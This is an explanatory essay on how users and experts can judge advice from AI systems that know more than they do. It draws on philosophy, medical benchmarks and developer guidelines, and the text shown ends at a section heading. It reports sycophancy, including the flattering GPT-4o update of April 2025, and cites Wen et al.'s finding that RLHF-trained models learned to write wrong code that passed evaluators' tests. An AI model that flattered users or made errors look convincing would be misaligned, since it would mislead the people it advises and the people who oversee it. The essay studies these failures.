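# Advice from AI systems that know more than their users: verification and warranted trust

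## The problem of advice that the user cannot assess

People seek advice when someone else probably knows better, as when a patient asks a doctor about a symptom or a tenant asks a lawyer about a lease. The expertise gap is the difference between what the adviser knows about a subject and what the person asking knows. Many requests for advice now go to AI systems, mostly chatbots that run on large language models. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 count of more than 700 million weekly users of OpenAI's ChatGPT, and most of their messages asked for information or practical guidance. The adviser may be a human expert or an AI system, and the user is whoever must decide whether to act on the advice.

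The lack of knowledge that leads a user to ask for advice also makes the advice hard to judge. A tenant who asks a lawyer what her lease means usually can't tell a sound reading from an unsound one. She can judge whether the answer is clear and whether it fits what she already believed, but a wrong answer can also be clear and fit her beliefs.

### Telling a doctor from a pretender

Plato raised this problem in the fourth century BC. In his *Charmides*, which W. R. M. Lamb translated in 1927, Socrates asks whether anyone can distinguish a real doctor from a pretender. His companion Critias has defined temperance as a "science of science", a knowledge of knowledge in general with no subject of its own. Socrates argues that this science would not help anyone identify a doctor. Someone who had it might recognise that a man knows something, but to find out whether he knows medicine, they would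 have to judge whether what he says about health and disease is true and whether his treatment is right. That takes medical knowledge, so only a doctor can recognise another doctor.

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that a layperson can rationally rely on an expert without being able to assess the expert's evidence. Suppose that an expert has evidence that smoking causes lung cancer and a layperson has none. The layperson may still have good reasons to think that the expert has good reasons, for instance because she has done the necessary research. Hardwig pointed out that the layperson's reasons help to show that the expert knows what she is talking about, but do not strengthen the case for the claim itself. The layperson may be unable to gather the expert's evidence, weigh it, or even follow it. But if beliefs held on this basis were irrational, Hardwig argued, so would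 be a very large share of what people believe in any complex society. He also thought that someone who insisted on working everything out for himself would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

One objection is that a reliable expert's word is itself evidence, much as a thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature for someone who does not know how thermometers work. Hardwig anticipated this and answered with an example of two experts who disagree. A layperson who sides with one of them adds nothing to the case against the other, because only the first expert's evidence does that. Hardwig conceded that the dispute might be about the meaning of "evidence" and fell back on a weaker claim, that the layperson's reasons depend on the expert's. Even on this weaker claim, if the expert had no good reasons, the layperson's belief is unsupported, and the layperson may never notice.

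The layperson also has no easy way to find out who the experts are. Hardwig wrote that a few pointed questions will expose the obvious quacks, but that to confirm a suspicion that one's doctor is incompetent, one would generally have to know what doctors know. The layperson can ask other doctors, but then has to rely on them too. Hardwig later (1991) described such trust as "at least partially blind". *Believing on Trust* (Kappel 2014) explains this blindness by arguing that the reasons a person's knowledge requires may include some that only other people have. Calling such trust blind is contentious, and *Experts* (Goldman 2001) replied to Hardwig that what a novice can find out about a speaker often makes a large difference to whether the novice should believe her.

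Hardwig did leave the layperson one ground for refusing to defer, the suspicion that the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying, or is giving way to pressure from colleagues. This suspicion matters more to a layperson than to another expert, who can test the argument directly.

### Correct advice, suitable advice and justified trust

People who ask whether advice is good are usually asking whether it is correct, whether it is good for this user given her circumstances and what she wants, and whether she is entitled to trust it. Whether she is entitled to trust it depends on the evidence she had when she decided. These questions are treated as one because their answers agree in easy cases, but the answers can differ. A doctor with an excellent record is sometimes wrong, and her patient is still entitled to believe her. A horoscope's advice to sell shares is correct if the market crashes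 the next day, but nobody is entitled to rely on it. A surgeon may be right that an operation is the most effective treatment, but it may not be good for a patient who would rather live with the condition.

A user can verify the advice, which means establishing whether a particular recommendation is correct, or she can check the adviser's record, credentials or interests. Verification settles only one case, so she has to start again with the next question. A check on the adviser carries over to many questions, but it will not catch an individual mistake by a generally good adviser. It also ultimately depends on someone having checked some of the advice.

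Experiments by Jones and colleagues show how much depends on learning whether the advice was correct. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them, for up to five minutes each, with a language model instructed to argue for one of the answers. In the first four conversations, one version of the model always argued for the right answer and another always for the wrong one. The fifth conversation measured how often participants still followed the model. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the previously right model 67% of the time and the previously wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the previously wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the previously right one 38%, a sign to Jones and colleagues that the two were equally persuasive.

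The questions were deliberately hard. A separate group of 90 students got 47% of them right, slightly worse than chance, so participants had very little knowledge of their own with which to judge the model's arguments. The set-up was also harsher than ordinary use, since developers do not normally instruct an assistant to defend falsehoods. Even so, five minutes of free questioning did not let participants reliably identify the correct answers.

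### A schedule, two medicines and a job abroad

How far a user can get depends heavily on what the advice is about.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, use the example of an organiser who receives a conference schedule from a language model, with the claim that it has no clashes. This means that every session fits the recorded availability of its speakers and its room, and that no two overlapping sessions share a speaker or a room. If Lee gives the keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sits on a panel that starts at 10:15, the organiser can refute the claim by comparing those two entries. Confirming the claim takes longer. If the schedule must meet 200 separate requirements and breaks only one, a check picked at random has one chance in 200 of finding the fault, so each passed check is weak evidence. But the organiser, or a short program, could in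 principle check all 200 before the conference opens, without any special knowledge.

A woman taking the antidepressant sertraline might ask an AI system whether she can add bupropion, another antidepressant. Doctors do prescribe the two together, but whether the combination suits her depends on the doses, what else she takes and whether she has ever had a seizure. She can read the package leaflets, but she may not realise which facts about herself matter, and so may leave them out of her question. A pharmacist with her records could check the answer within minutes. Waiting to see what happens is a poor substitute, because harm may take weeks to appear, and if none appears she still will not know whether the advice was sound or she was lucky.

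Language models have had trouble with this sort of question. In *RxSafeBench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) put models through 2,443 simulated consultations in which they had to choose a suitable medicine from a list. The models did not reliably account for interactions and contraindications, especially when the conversation only implied the risk, as it would if the patient were unaware of it. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) tabulates which dangers six models noticed or missed. Only one, Claude Opus 4.5, identified the interaction between bupropion and sertraline. The study was designed to reproduce mistakes, so its table doesn't show how often they happen in ordinary use, and developers have released newer models since. Better models may not fully solve the problem. *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions*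 (2026) describes MIND, a cautious model for psychiatric questions that generally could not answer those about interactions. Its developers thought this was appropriate because most such questions depend heavily on context and should go to a clinician.

The last case is a man who has been offered a three-year post in another country. His partner would have to give up her job, and his parents are getting old. He describes all this to an AI system, which recommends that he accept. Within a week he can check the visa rules, the tax and the rents himself, but not whether he should go. People who have made a similar move can tell him how it went for them, but no one can check the recommendation for him as the pharmacist could, because the right choice depends on what he cares about and on how he would take to a life he has not tried. The results will take years to appear, and even if he goes and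 is happy, he will not know how three years at home would have gone.

For the schedule, correctness is almost all that matters. The woman's question also has a better and a worse answer, but she needs someone else's help to find the better one. In the man's case, it is doubtful that "correct" means anything other than "good for him".

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a program that takes text and computes how likely each possible next word, or fragment of a word, is. Developers first train it on an enormous quantity of text. The model predicts the next fragment, and a training procedure compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the actual fragment more probable. To predict passages on pharmacology or contract law well, the model has to capture much of what they convey, which accounts for much of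 its breadth of knowledge. To write an answer, the model selects a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Many current systems also write out lengthy reasoning before they reply, and can search the web or run code.

After this first stage, a model can continue text, but its continuations are not necessarily helpful. Developers therefore train it further, in part on human approval. Commonly, people read two answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. The developer uses many such comparisons to train a second model that predicts people's preferences, then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher on those predictions. In mathematics and programming, developers can often reward correct results directly. Much advice can't be tested this way, so developers have to use approval as a proxy for quality. The expertise gap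 therefore affects training too, because a rater who does not know that an answer is missing a drug warning cannot mark it down for the omission.

Hallucination is one of the two kinds of error that concern the user most. A model hallucinates when it produces fluent statements that are false or unsupported, such as a reference to a court case that never took place. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers also count contradictions and departures from the source material as hallucinations. Models produce true and false sentences by the same word-by-word procedure, and both may read equally well. A human adviser who is out of her depth may suddenly become vague, which can warn the listener, but a model may give a precise dose or page number without any basis for it.

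Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to say what pleases the user at the expense of accuracy. Training on approval can encourage it, since people often like to hear that they are right. The system may encourage the man with the job offer to accept if he describes the post with enthusiasm, but support his staying if he dwells on his parents, even though the facts are the same. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues analysed, flattery was the strategy most associated with successful persuasion, though it may simply have accompanied other things that worked. Hardwig allowed bias as a reason for refusing to defer, and sycophancy is close to that kind of bias, except that it favours whatever the layperson already thinks.

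### Better than most users, with errors they cannot see

The best recent evidence from medicine suggests that AI systems outperform most of the people who consult them, including some doctors. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) is based on 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice. Specialists rated thousands of possible actions in these cases as beneficial or harmful. The current version reports automated tests from May and June 2026 and a randomised study of 101 American generalist physicians. Physicians with access to GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, did better than those with only conventional resources, but still scored below many of the AI systems working alone. A patient asking the same question presumably knows much less than these physicians.

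Following the AI systems' medical recommendations directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for even the worst model. Specialists judged the potential for harm from case records, and no patient acted on the advice. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, in which the system left out a test, treatment or referral that the patient needed.

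*IatroBench* (2026) supports the same conclusion. All six models it tested scored worse for harm through omission than for harm through wrong recommendations. A version of Claude Opus did the scoring, and Opus was also one of the six models, so the ranking of the models deserves less confidence than the finding that all six scored worse on omission.

Omissions are the hardest errors for a user to catch. Unlike a false statement, a missing warning gives her nothing to look up or show to someone, and every sentence she does check may be true. In the study by Wu and colleagues, the physicians made omissions of their own, frequently leaving valuable recommendations from the model out of their plans. Had they kept these recommendations, the combined answers would have beaten both the physicians and the AI system as they had used it.

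## Good advice as advice the user endorses

An obvious way to find out whether advice was good is to ask the person who received it, but the answer will depend on when they are asked and what they know by then. Immediate endorsement is approval given on first reading the advice. The man with the job offer may approve of the recommendation at this point because it is clear, addresses his worries and favors the choice he was already leaning toward. Later endorsement is approval given after acting on the advice, as when he says after three years abroad that he is glad he followed it. Informed endorsement is the approval he would give if he knew every relevant fact, including how both choices would turn out, and reasoned without mistakes.

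A developer can collect immediate endorsement with a button under each answer, but has to go back to the user to collect later endorsement. Informed endorsement can only be estimated, because no user is ever fully informed.

### Why the verdict might belong to the user

The case for endorsement has three premises. People have authority over their own ends, so nobody else can decide whether the man should care more about his career or his parents. They also know their own circumstances better than an adviser does. And an adviser wrongs people when she substitutes her own idea of what is good for them, even if they end up content. If all three are true, the user seems to be the right person to judge whether the advice was good.

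Users have authority over their goals, but not over what will achieve them. The woman taking sertraline wants to feel better without putting herself in danger, and no pharmacist would tell her to want something else. Whether adding bupropion would achieve this is a question of pharmacology, and her approval does not change the answer. Users may also be unsure of their goals. The man may be asking for advice partly because he has not worked out how much his career matters to him, so the adviser would have no fixed view to defer to.

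John Stuart Mill defended the claim about circumstances in *On Liberty* (1859), writing that the most ordinary person has far better means of knowing his own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can have. This is often true; only the man knows how his parents have sounded on the phone lately. But the woman taking sertraline may know that she once had a seizure without knowing that it matters, so she may endorse an answer that is dangerous for her.

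The premise about being wronged conflates judging someone's choice by one's own standards with taking the decision away from them. A doctor may think her patient is making a mistake in refusing surgery, tell him so, and then respect his refusal. She has judged his choice by her own standards without wronging him. She would wrong him if she operated anyway, or used a false prognosis to frighten him into consenting. So the premise supports a rule about who decides, but leaves open whether the advice was good.

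A defender of endorsement could answer that an AI system advises millions of people at once, so even if it never overrides anybody, a view of the good life built in by its developer will affect which considerations it raises first and which it never raises. This seems right, and it is a reason to show users the assumptions behind the advice, but it doesn't follow that their approval makes the advice good.

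### Approval on reading the answer

People tend to like agreement, and this affects how they rate advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) compared people's ratings of sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI systems in two studies, one with hypothetical situations and one with live conversations. In both, participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, an estimated difference of 0.64 with hypothetical situations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.97) and 0.46 in live conversations (0.27 to 0.66). The paper also found that sycophantic answers can impair users' judgement, so participants gave higher ratings to the answers that were worse for them.

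A 9% difference is modest, and a rating is not a decision to act. The difference matters more once a developer trains a system on such ratings, because training can pick up a small but consistent preference.

A further problem is that approval can rise without answers becoming more accurate. Suppose that 60% of a model's answers are correct, and that raters approve of 90% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. They then approve of 70% of all answers (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4). Training can raise this figure to 80% by making 80% of the answers correct, in which case one approved answer in ten is wrong. It can also raise it to 80% by leaving accuracy unchanged and making the wrong answers more convincing, so that raters approve of 65% of them. About one approved answer in three is then wrong. A developer who looks only at approval cannot distinguish between these outcomes.

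*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that models trained on human approval could learn to convince people that wrong answers were right. The study measured how accurately people judged a model's answers before and after this training, which is technically called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). On programming tasks, the trained models wrote partly incorrect programs that still passed every test the evaluators had designed. These programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. Wen and colleagues used standard methods and did not set out to train a deceptive model, whereas some earlier work had used rewards designed to be exploited. Their models are now old, so the experiment is better evidence that this can happen than of how often it happens in current systems.

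OpenAI ran into a related problem with GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. It released an update to the model on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's tests before the release missed this. The company said it trains its models on several signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. So a model can become too eager to please even when user approval is only one of its training signals. Sycophancy can also take other forms, such as abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees.

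People do not always choose the adviser who agrees with them, though. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) separated agreement with a person's decision from agreement with her reasons. In their study, 121 people in the United States and Britain filled in a 21-item questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. For example, someone who puts family first might have to choose between a promotion and more time with her children. One adviser recommended the family time because being present is how she cares for them. Another recommended the same choice, but because refusing the promotion now would leave her free for a bigger offer later. The third recommended the promotion because the money was how she would look after her children in the long run. Participants then picked the adviser they would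 want to ask about a similar decision.

In 40% of choices, participants picked the adviser that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite decision. They picked the adviser that matched both their reasons and their decision in 31%, and the one that matched only their decision in 29%. Park and colleagues suggest that people may welcome an alternative when the argument for it rests on values they hold.

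The figures could also result from the study's design. Two of the three advisers always recommended the same option, so participants who liked that option had two advisers to choose from, while those who liked the other had only one. If people had ignored the reasons, liked the shared recommendation 60% of the time and then picked one of its two advisers at random, the shares would have been 40% for the lone adviser and 30% for each of the others, almost exactly what the study found. Of the two advisers that agreed, the one with matching reasons had no detectable advantage. The researchers also inferred each participant's favoured decision from the questionnaire, so participants may sometimes have preferred the "opposite" recommendation. The study is therefore weak evidence that people resist being told what they want to hear.

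The preference faded when participants chose among the same advisers for new tasks without seeing what the advisers would say. The balance between the adviser that matched both and the one that matched only the reasons shifted by 12.9 percentage points towards the full match (95% confidence interval 5.0 to 20.6), although no adviser was reliably ahead. Participants could now also refuse all three advisers, and did so in 12% of cases when the adviser would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act on their behalf. Evidently, people can like an adviser's answer enough to consult it again without being willing to let it act for them.

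### Approval after living with the result

After the conference, its organiser knows whether any speaker had to be in two rooms at once, so her endorsement of the schedule is much better informed than her first impression was. But the woman who added bupropion and felt better may just have been lucky.

The man might later endorse whichever answer the system gave him. Suppose that he accepts the post. He learns the language, makes friends and does work he is proud of, and after three years he says that the advice to go was the best he ever had. Now suppose that the system had told him to stay. He sees his parents every week during what turn out to be his father's last good years, his partner gets a promotion, and after three years he is equally grateful. His gratitude is sincere in both cases, but it doesn't show that one recommendation was better than the other.

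If the two lives really would have been about equally good, both may have been good advice, and it may not have mattered which he got. But people often grow attached to what they have, so they can be glad of a life that was clearly the worse of the two on offer. The man who went abroad does not miss the evenings with his father the way the man who stayed would have missed them if he had lost them. Asking how glad he is, instead of whether he is glad, helps less than one might hope, because each man rates his life by standards he acquired while living it.

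L. A. Paul gave the standard account of such choices in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people what they could not have learned any other way, and also change what they care about. Her best-known realistic example is having a first child. Before such a choice, a person can't reliably value the outcome by imagining it, and it is unclear whether their present or future preferences should count. Paul suggested that they can instead ask whether they want to discover what the new life would be like and who they would become. The man could answer this question now, and a good adviser might ask him it.

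A fair objection is that he can also learn from the thousands of people who have taken jobs abroad and can report whether they regret it. Paul answered this kind of objection by saying that such reports describe how others fared, and that someone who relied on them alone would be setting aside his own point of view on his own life. This seems too strong if it means that he should ignore the reports. If most people in his position came home early and unhappy, an adviser who knew this and kept it from him would have advised him badly.

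Advice can also change the person who later judges it. A system that he consults every week might keep returning to his ambition and seldom mention his parents. After a year, he may care more about his career than he did before, and approve of the advice that caused the change. Good teachers and friends change people's values too, so the change alone is no objection. The change is a problem if flattery and a one-sided choice of topics produced it, rather than his own consideration of reasons he could have questioned. His later approval cannot show which happened, because he would be satisfied in either case.

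### What a fully informed user would want

If actual approval is a poor guide because users lack information, one remedy is to ask what they would approve of if they had it. Peter Railton developed the best-known version in *Facts and Values* (1986). On his account, a person's good is what she would want her actual self to want if she were fully and vividly informed and made no errors in reasoning. In another paper that year, he gave the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know he is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. An informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids.

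Philosophers call such accounts ideal-adviser theories because the informed self advises the actual one. The advice depends on what the informed self would want *for* the actual self, because the two are in different situations. A woman who knew everything about her medicines would not need a pharmacist, but she would want her actual self to see one.

This handles the objections about medicines and flattery well. A fully informed woman would know about the seizure risk, so she would not endorse the answer that left it out, and she would recognize a convincing error. She would still judge by what she cares about, which respects her authority over her own goals.

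It is much less clear that an informed version of the man could compare his two possible lives. David Sobel raised this difficulty in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). The informed self would need first-hand knowledge of both three years abroad and three years at home. If he lived one life after the other, the first would affect his experience of the second. If he lost his memory of the first in between, he would have to recover it to compare them, and it is doubtful that he could then fully take in both lives at once. Connie Rosati argued in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that someone who had absorbed so much might be a very different person. The actual man could then reasonably ask why that person's preferences should determine what is good for him.

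A more modest version avoids some of this. It would correct only the false beliefs and important gaps that affect the decision, and otherwise leave the person as she is. This works for the woman, who needs to learn perhaps two or three facts, but deciding which gaps are important takes the knowledge of the subject that she lacks. The man would learn about the taxes, the rents and the experience of other emigrants, and he might still be torn.

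Economists have had a similar argument about public policy. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed in *Nudge* (2008) that governments and employers should arrange choices so as to make people better off "as judged by themselves". In a cafeteria, people choose more fruit if it comes first in the line. Robert Sugden objected that a person who takes whichever comes first, fruit or cake, may have no hidden, consistent preference for the planner to discover. In reply, Sunstein pointed to easier cases. A driver who uses a navigation device wants help reaching a destination, and some people say that they lack self-control and would like help. He acknowledged that the criterion is harder to apply when the arrangement shapes what people prefer. Sugden was not persuaded that regretting a weakness amounts to asking somebody else to correct it.

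The conference organiser is like Sunstein's driver, and the man is closer to the person in the cafeteria. If he leans towards going when the system mentions his career first and towards staying when it mentions his parents first, there may be no single answer to what he would want on reflection. If so, a system that gives him one answer has partly created his preference.

### What developers say they aim for

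The two developers that have published detailed standards for their assistants both reject the user's immediate approval as the goal. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which the company uses in training, describes the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models. To be helpful, Claude should consider what the user is asking for, the goal behind her request and the standards she has left unstated, as well as her long-term well-being and her right to make decisions about her own life. Claude may let her depend on it in ways that she "would endorse on reflection". For instance, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it.

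Besides looking to users' endorsement, Anthropic says Claude should draw on what humanity has learned about being a good presence in someone's life, including that flattery and isolation are harmful and that moralising is disrespectful. This is meant to help Claude serve people's long-term interests without imposing its own idea of what is good for them. Anthropic also wants people to leave conversations feeling better off. That hope is reasonable, but the feeling is a poor test of advice, since the participants who rated sycophantic answers higher might well have reported it too.

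OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the new version is meant to help models use judgement where their instructions run out, while staying faithful to what people intend. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) quotes the passage most relevant to endorsement, in which OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and equally against one that privately decides what a person really wants. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, to consequences he has overlooked, or to more time to think. If he is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that he may regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what he would eventually decide as a decision he has already made.

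This is close to informed endorsement, except that the user keeps the decision. OpenAI also applies the idea to a case much like the man's. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that a model helping someone compare job offers may use priorities he has mentioned before, such as predictable hours, if it makes these assumptions visible and lets him correct them. It should not slant its answer merely because it infers that he would like that. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a user who once called himself a committed Democrat should therefore still get both sides of a Supreme Court decision unless he explicitly asks for a partisan account.

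OpenAI has also had to decide which of a user's conflicting judgements should count. In one of its examples, a user has told the model to stop him ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate cake. OpenAI says the model should check with him and place the order if he confirms that he wants an exception. Mowshowitz thinks users should be able to bind themselves more firmly, so that their earlier decision at least takes some effort to undo. The theories of informed endorsement do not settle the dispute, since the user may know everything relevant on both occasions and still want different things.

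These documents state what the companies intend. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, and Anthropic makes a similar reservation about Claude. Both companies also have a commercial interest in people coming back, and people are more likely to come back if they liked the last answer.

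Even a model that followed these standards perfectly would have to predict what a user would think on reflection. The user cannot check that prediction, but she can check the assumptions the model made about her if it states them. When a model tells the man that it has assumed he wants predictable hours, he is the best person to say whether he does. The woman taking sertraline can likewise correct a statement about her history, but she cannot correct an omission she does not notice.

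## Good advice as advice that experts approve

The woman taking sertraline can't tell that an answer has left out the risk of seizures, but a pharmacist reading it probably can. Expert audit uses this difference by having people qualified in the subject assess the advice, usually against written criteria. The pharmacist can find the omission without meeting the woman, and before anyone acts on the answer.

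### From a sample of conversations to a score

An audit starts with a sample of conversations, which the organisers may collect from real users or ask experts to write. This choice can affect the results as much as the grading does. Almost any current system will score well on everyday questions about colds and much worse on questions that doctors wrote to expose its weaknesses.

Experts then write a rubric for each question, which lists what a good answer would contain and what it should avoid, and gives each criterion points according to its importance. "Asks whether she has ever had a seizure" is a better criterion than "is suitably cautious", because two graders are more likely to apply it the same way. Specialists read the answers and decide which criteria each one meets. The organisers give some answers to several specialists and measure how often they agree.

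Specialists are expensive, so organisers often have a language model grade most of the answers. They give the model the rubric and compare its decisions with the specialists' on the same answers. If the model agrees with the specialists about as often as they agree with each other, the organisers let it grade the rest.

Suppose the woman asks whether she can add bupropion and gets this answer: "Yes. Doctors often prescribe bupropion with sertraline, and the combination is generally safe. Take it in the morning, because it can keep you awake, and check with your doctor before you start." A group of pharmacists might grade it as follows.

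| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about past seizures, or warns that bupropion can cause them | +10 | No |
| Tells her to check with a doctor or pharmacist before starting | +7 | Yes |
| Asks about her doses and other medicines | +6 | No |
| Names a symptom that should make her seek help | +4 | No |
| States correctly that doctors prescribe the two together | +3 | Yes |
| Uses language she can understand | +2 | Yes |
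| Tells her without qualification that the combination is safe | −8 | Disputed |

An ideal answer would earn 32 points. This one earns 12, or 37.5%, if the grader accepts "generally" as a qualification. A stricter grader would deduct 8 points, leaving 4, or 12.5%.

The total can also hide the most important failure. If the answer had asked about her doses and mentioned a rash as a warning symptom, it would have earned 22 points, or 69%, without mentioning seizures. Organisers who care about safety therefore have to report how often answers fail the most heavily weighted criteria, as well as the average score.

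### HealthBench and GDPval

The best-known medical audit is OpenAI's HealthBench. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of the field, it contains 5,000 health conversations on seven themes, and OpenAI developed it with 262 doctors from 60 countries. Answers are graded against criteria worth between −10 and +10 points each. The main problem the survey identified was reliability, since the models' worst-case scores were a third lower than their average ones. To test the grading, OpenAI had 186 of the doctors make 60,896 judgements. For each one, a doctor read a conversation and one answer to it, then decided whether the answer met a single criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) later analysed these judgements.

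In April 2026 OpenAI released a harder test, HealthBench Professional, which covers consultations, medical writing and research. About a third of its conversations come from doctors trying to find the models' weaknesses (The Decoder, *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*), and OpenAI gave the hardest conversations extra weight. Doctors who wrote their own answers with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 in a version of ChatGPT built for clinicians.

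Scores have since risen. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its newest model, lists scores of 63.4% for Astra, 60.9% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 52.1% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI wrote the test, ran the Claude models on it and used GPT-5.4 as the grader, so independent auditors should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on the ranking.

Astra's score of 63.4% is its share of the available points on deliberately difficult conversations, so it doesn't mean that Astra gives bad advice a third of the time. Before launching ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI had doctors try it in their everyday work, and they rated 99.6% of the responses in 6,924 conversations safe and accurate. Those doctors were grading answers to ordinary requests, and an answer can be safe and accurate while missing much of what would earn points on a rubric.

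Outside medicine, the largest audit of this kind is probably OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). *GDPval* collected 1,320 tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, including law, finance and nursing. The professionals averaged 14 years of experience and based the tasks on their own work. For 220 of the tasks, other members of the same occupation compared unlabelled work by an AI system and a human professional. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the human in 47.6% of comparisons. Anthropic has since replaced it with much stronger models, so the figure describes the systems of a year ago.

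These graders chose between whole pieces of work instead of marking criteria one by one, and appearance affected their choices. Claude did especially well on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy. The blinding was also imperfect, since xAI's model Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

The case for such audits is that experts can find errors users miss, and do so before anyone is hurt. The specialists in the study by Wu and colleagues caught omissions this way. In GDPval, experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost and rated about 3% of the failures catastrophic, a category that included wrong diagnoses and recommendations to commit fraud. Few users could do this work themselves, since even the professionals took more than an hour over each comparison.

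An audit helps the woman taking sertraline only indirectly, because it almost certainly won't include her conversation. She can learn from it how good the system generally is, but not whether the answer she received is one of the bad ones.

### When experts disagree

Doctors disagreed about whether the answer met the criterion in 22.5% of the HealthBench cases that Borgohain and Mariathas studied. They judged that it did 77% of the time, and two doctors who said "met" at random at that rate would have disagreed in about 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). The real doctors therefore agreed more often than they would have by chance, but by a smaller margin than one might expect of specialists with a written criterion.

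Very little of this disagreement comes from a few unusually strict or lenient doctors. Differences between individual doctors accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. Borgohain and Mariathas could explain only a little of that remainder. Doctors disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously phrased, but in only 13.4% where the medical question itself was uncertain, about the same as where nothing was uncertain (13.2%). This is probably because doctors fill gaps differently. If the woman doesn't mention her medical history, one doctor may assume that it is unremarkable and another may think that the answer should have included a question about it. But missing information explained only about 3% of the disagreement.

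GDPval's graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, compared with 50% if they had picked winners at random. When experts re-examined the comparisons GPT-5 had lost, they judged GPT-5's work to be better in 23% of their ratings.

Random disagreements matter less in a large audit, because a harsh verdict on one answer tends to cancel out a generous one on another. A mistake that most experts share doesn't cancel out, and an automated grader chosen for its agreement with experts will tend to repeat it. The grader can also have its own biases. Patwardhan and colleagues built a grader from GPT-5 that agreed with human experts 66% of the time overall, but less often when it graded work by capable OpenAI models. They connected this with earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. The same bias could affect HealthBench Professional, where an OpenAI model grades OpenAI's models and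 their competitors.

### Whether expert labels are true

Developers often call the answers they use to train and test a system "ground truth". In *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023) define ground truth as information known to be true from objective, empirical evidence. But in practice it is often a record of what some experts concluded, so Lebovitz and colleagues advise managers to find out where it came from before relying on a reported accuracy.

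The advice in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) came from a study at a large American hospital. The researchers spent eleven months watching senior radiologists evaluate five AI tools for reading medical images. All five had scored highly against labels supplied by qualified experts, but none met expectations when the hospital tried them on its own cases. One tool meant to outline brain tumours included half the scalp in its outline.

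The radiologists concluded that the labels recorded experts' decisions but not how they reached them. A radiologist who suspects breast cancer may compare several kinds of image, while the ultrasound tool used only two marked areas on an ultrasound scan. Lebovitz and colleagues call this the difference between "know-what" and "know-how".

The hospital's own trials also relied on expert labels. For the tool that estimated a child's bone age from an X-ray of the hand, the hospital took the average of two senior radiologists' estimates as the correct answer. The trials therefore showed that a tool could agree with one group of experts and disagree with another, and one of the radiologists wondered whether the hospital just used different standards from the developers. No further test can settle a child's bone age, whereas a biopsy can often settle whether a lump is cancer. The lack of an agreed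 answer doesn't excuse every failure, though, because a tumour outline that includes the scalp is wrong by anyone's standard.

Experts can also disagree with their own earlier judgments. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research by Jackson and colleagues (2017) in which pathologists diagnosed the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline finding, they repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time. No doctor in the HealthBench data graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement in that data comes from individual doctors being inconsistent.

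The hospital's tools were image classifiers from 2019, and current language models can use a patient's history as well as her scans. But a rubric still records experts' conclusions, so the same questions apply about who wrote it and whether anything besides their opinion supports it.

### What a grader does not see

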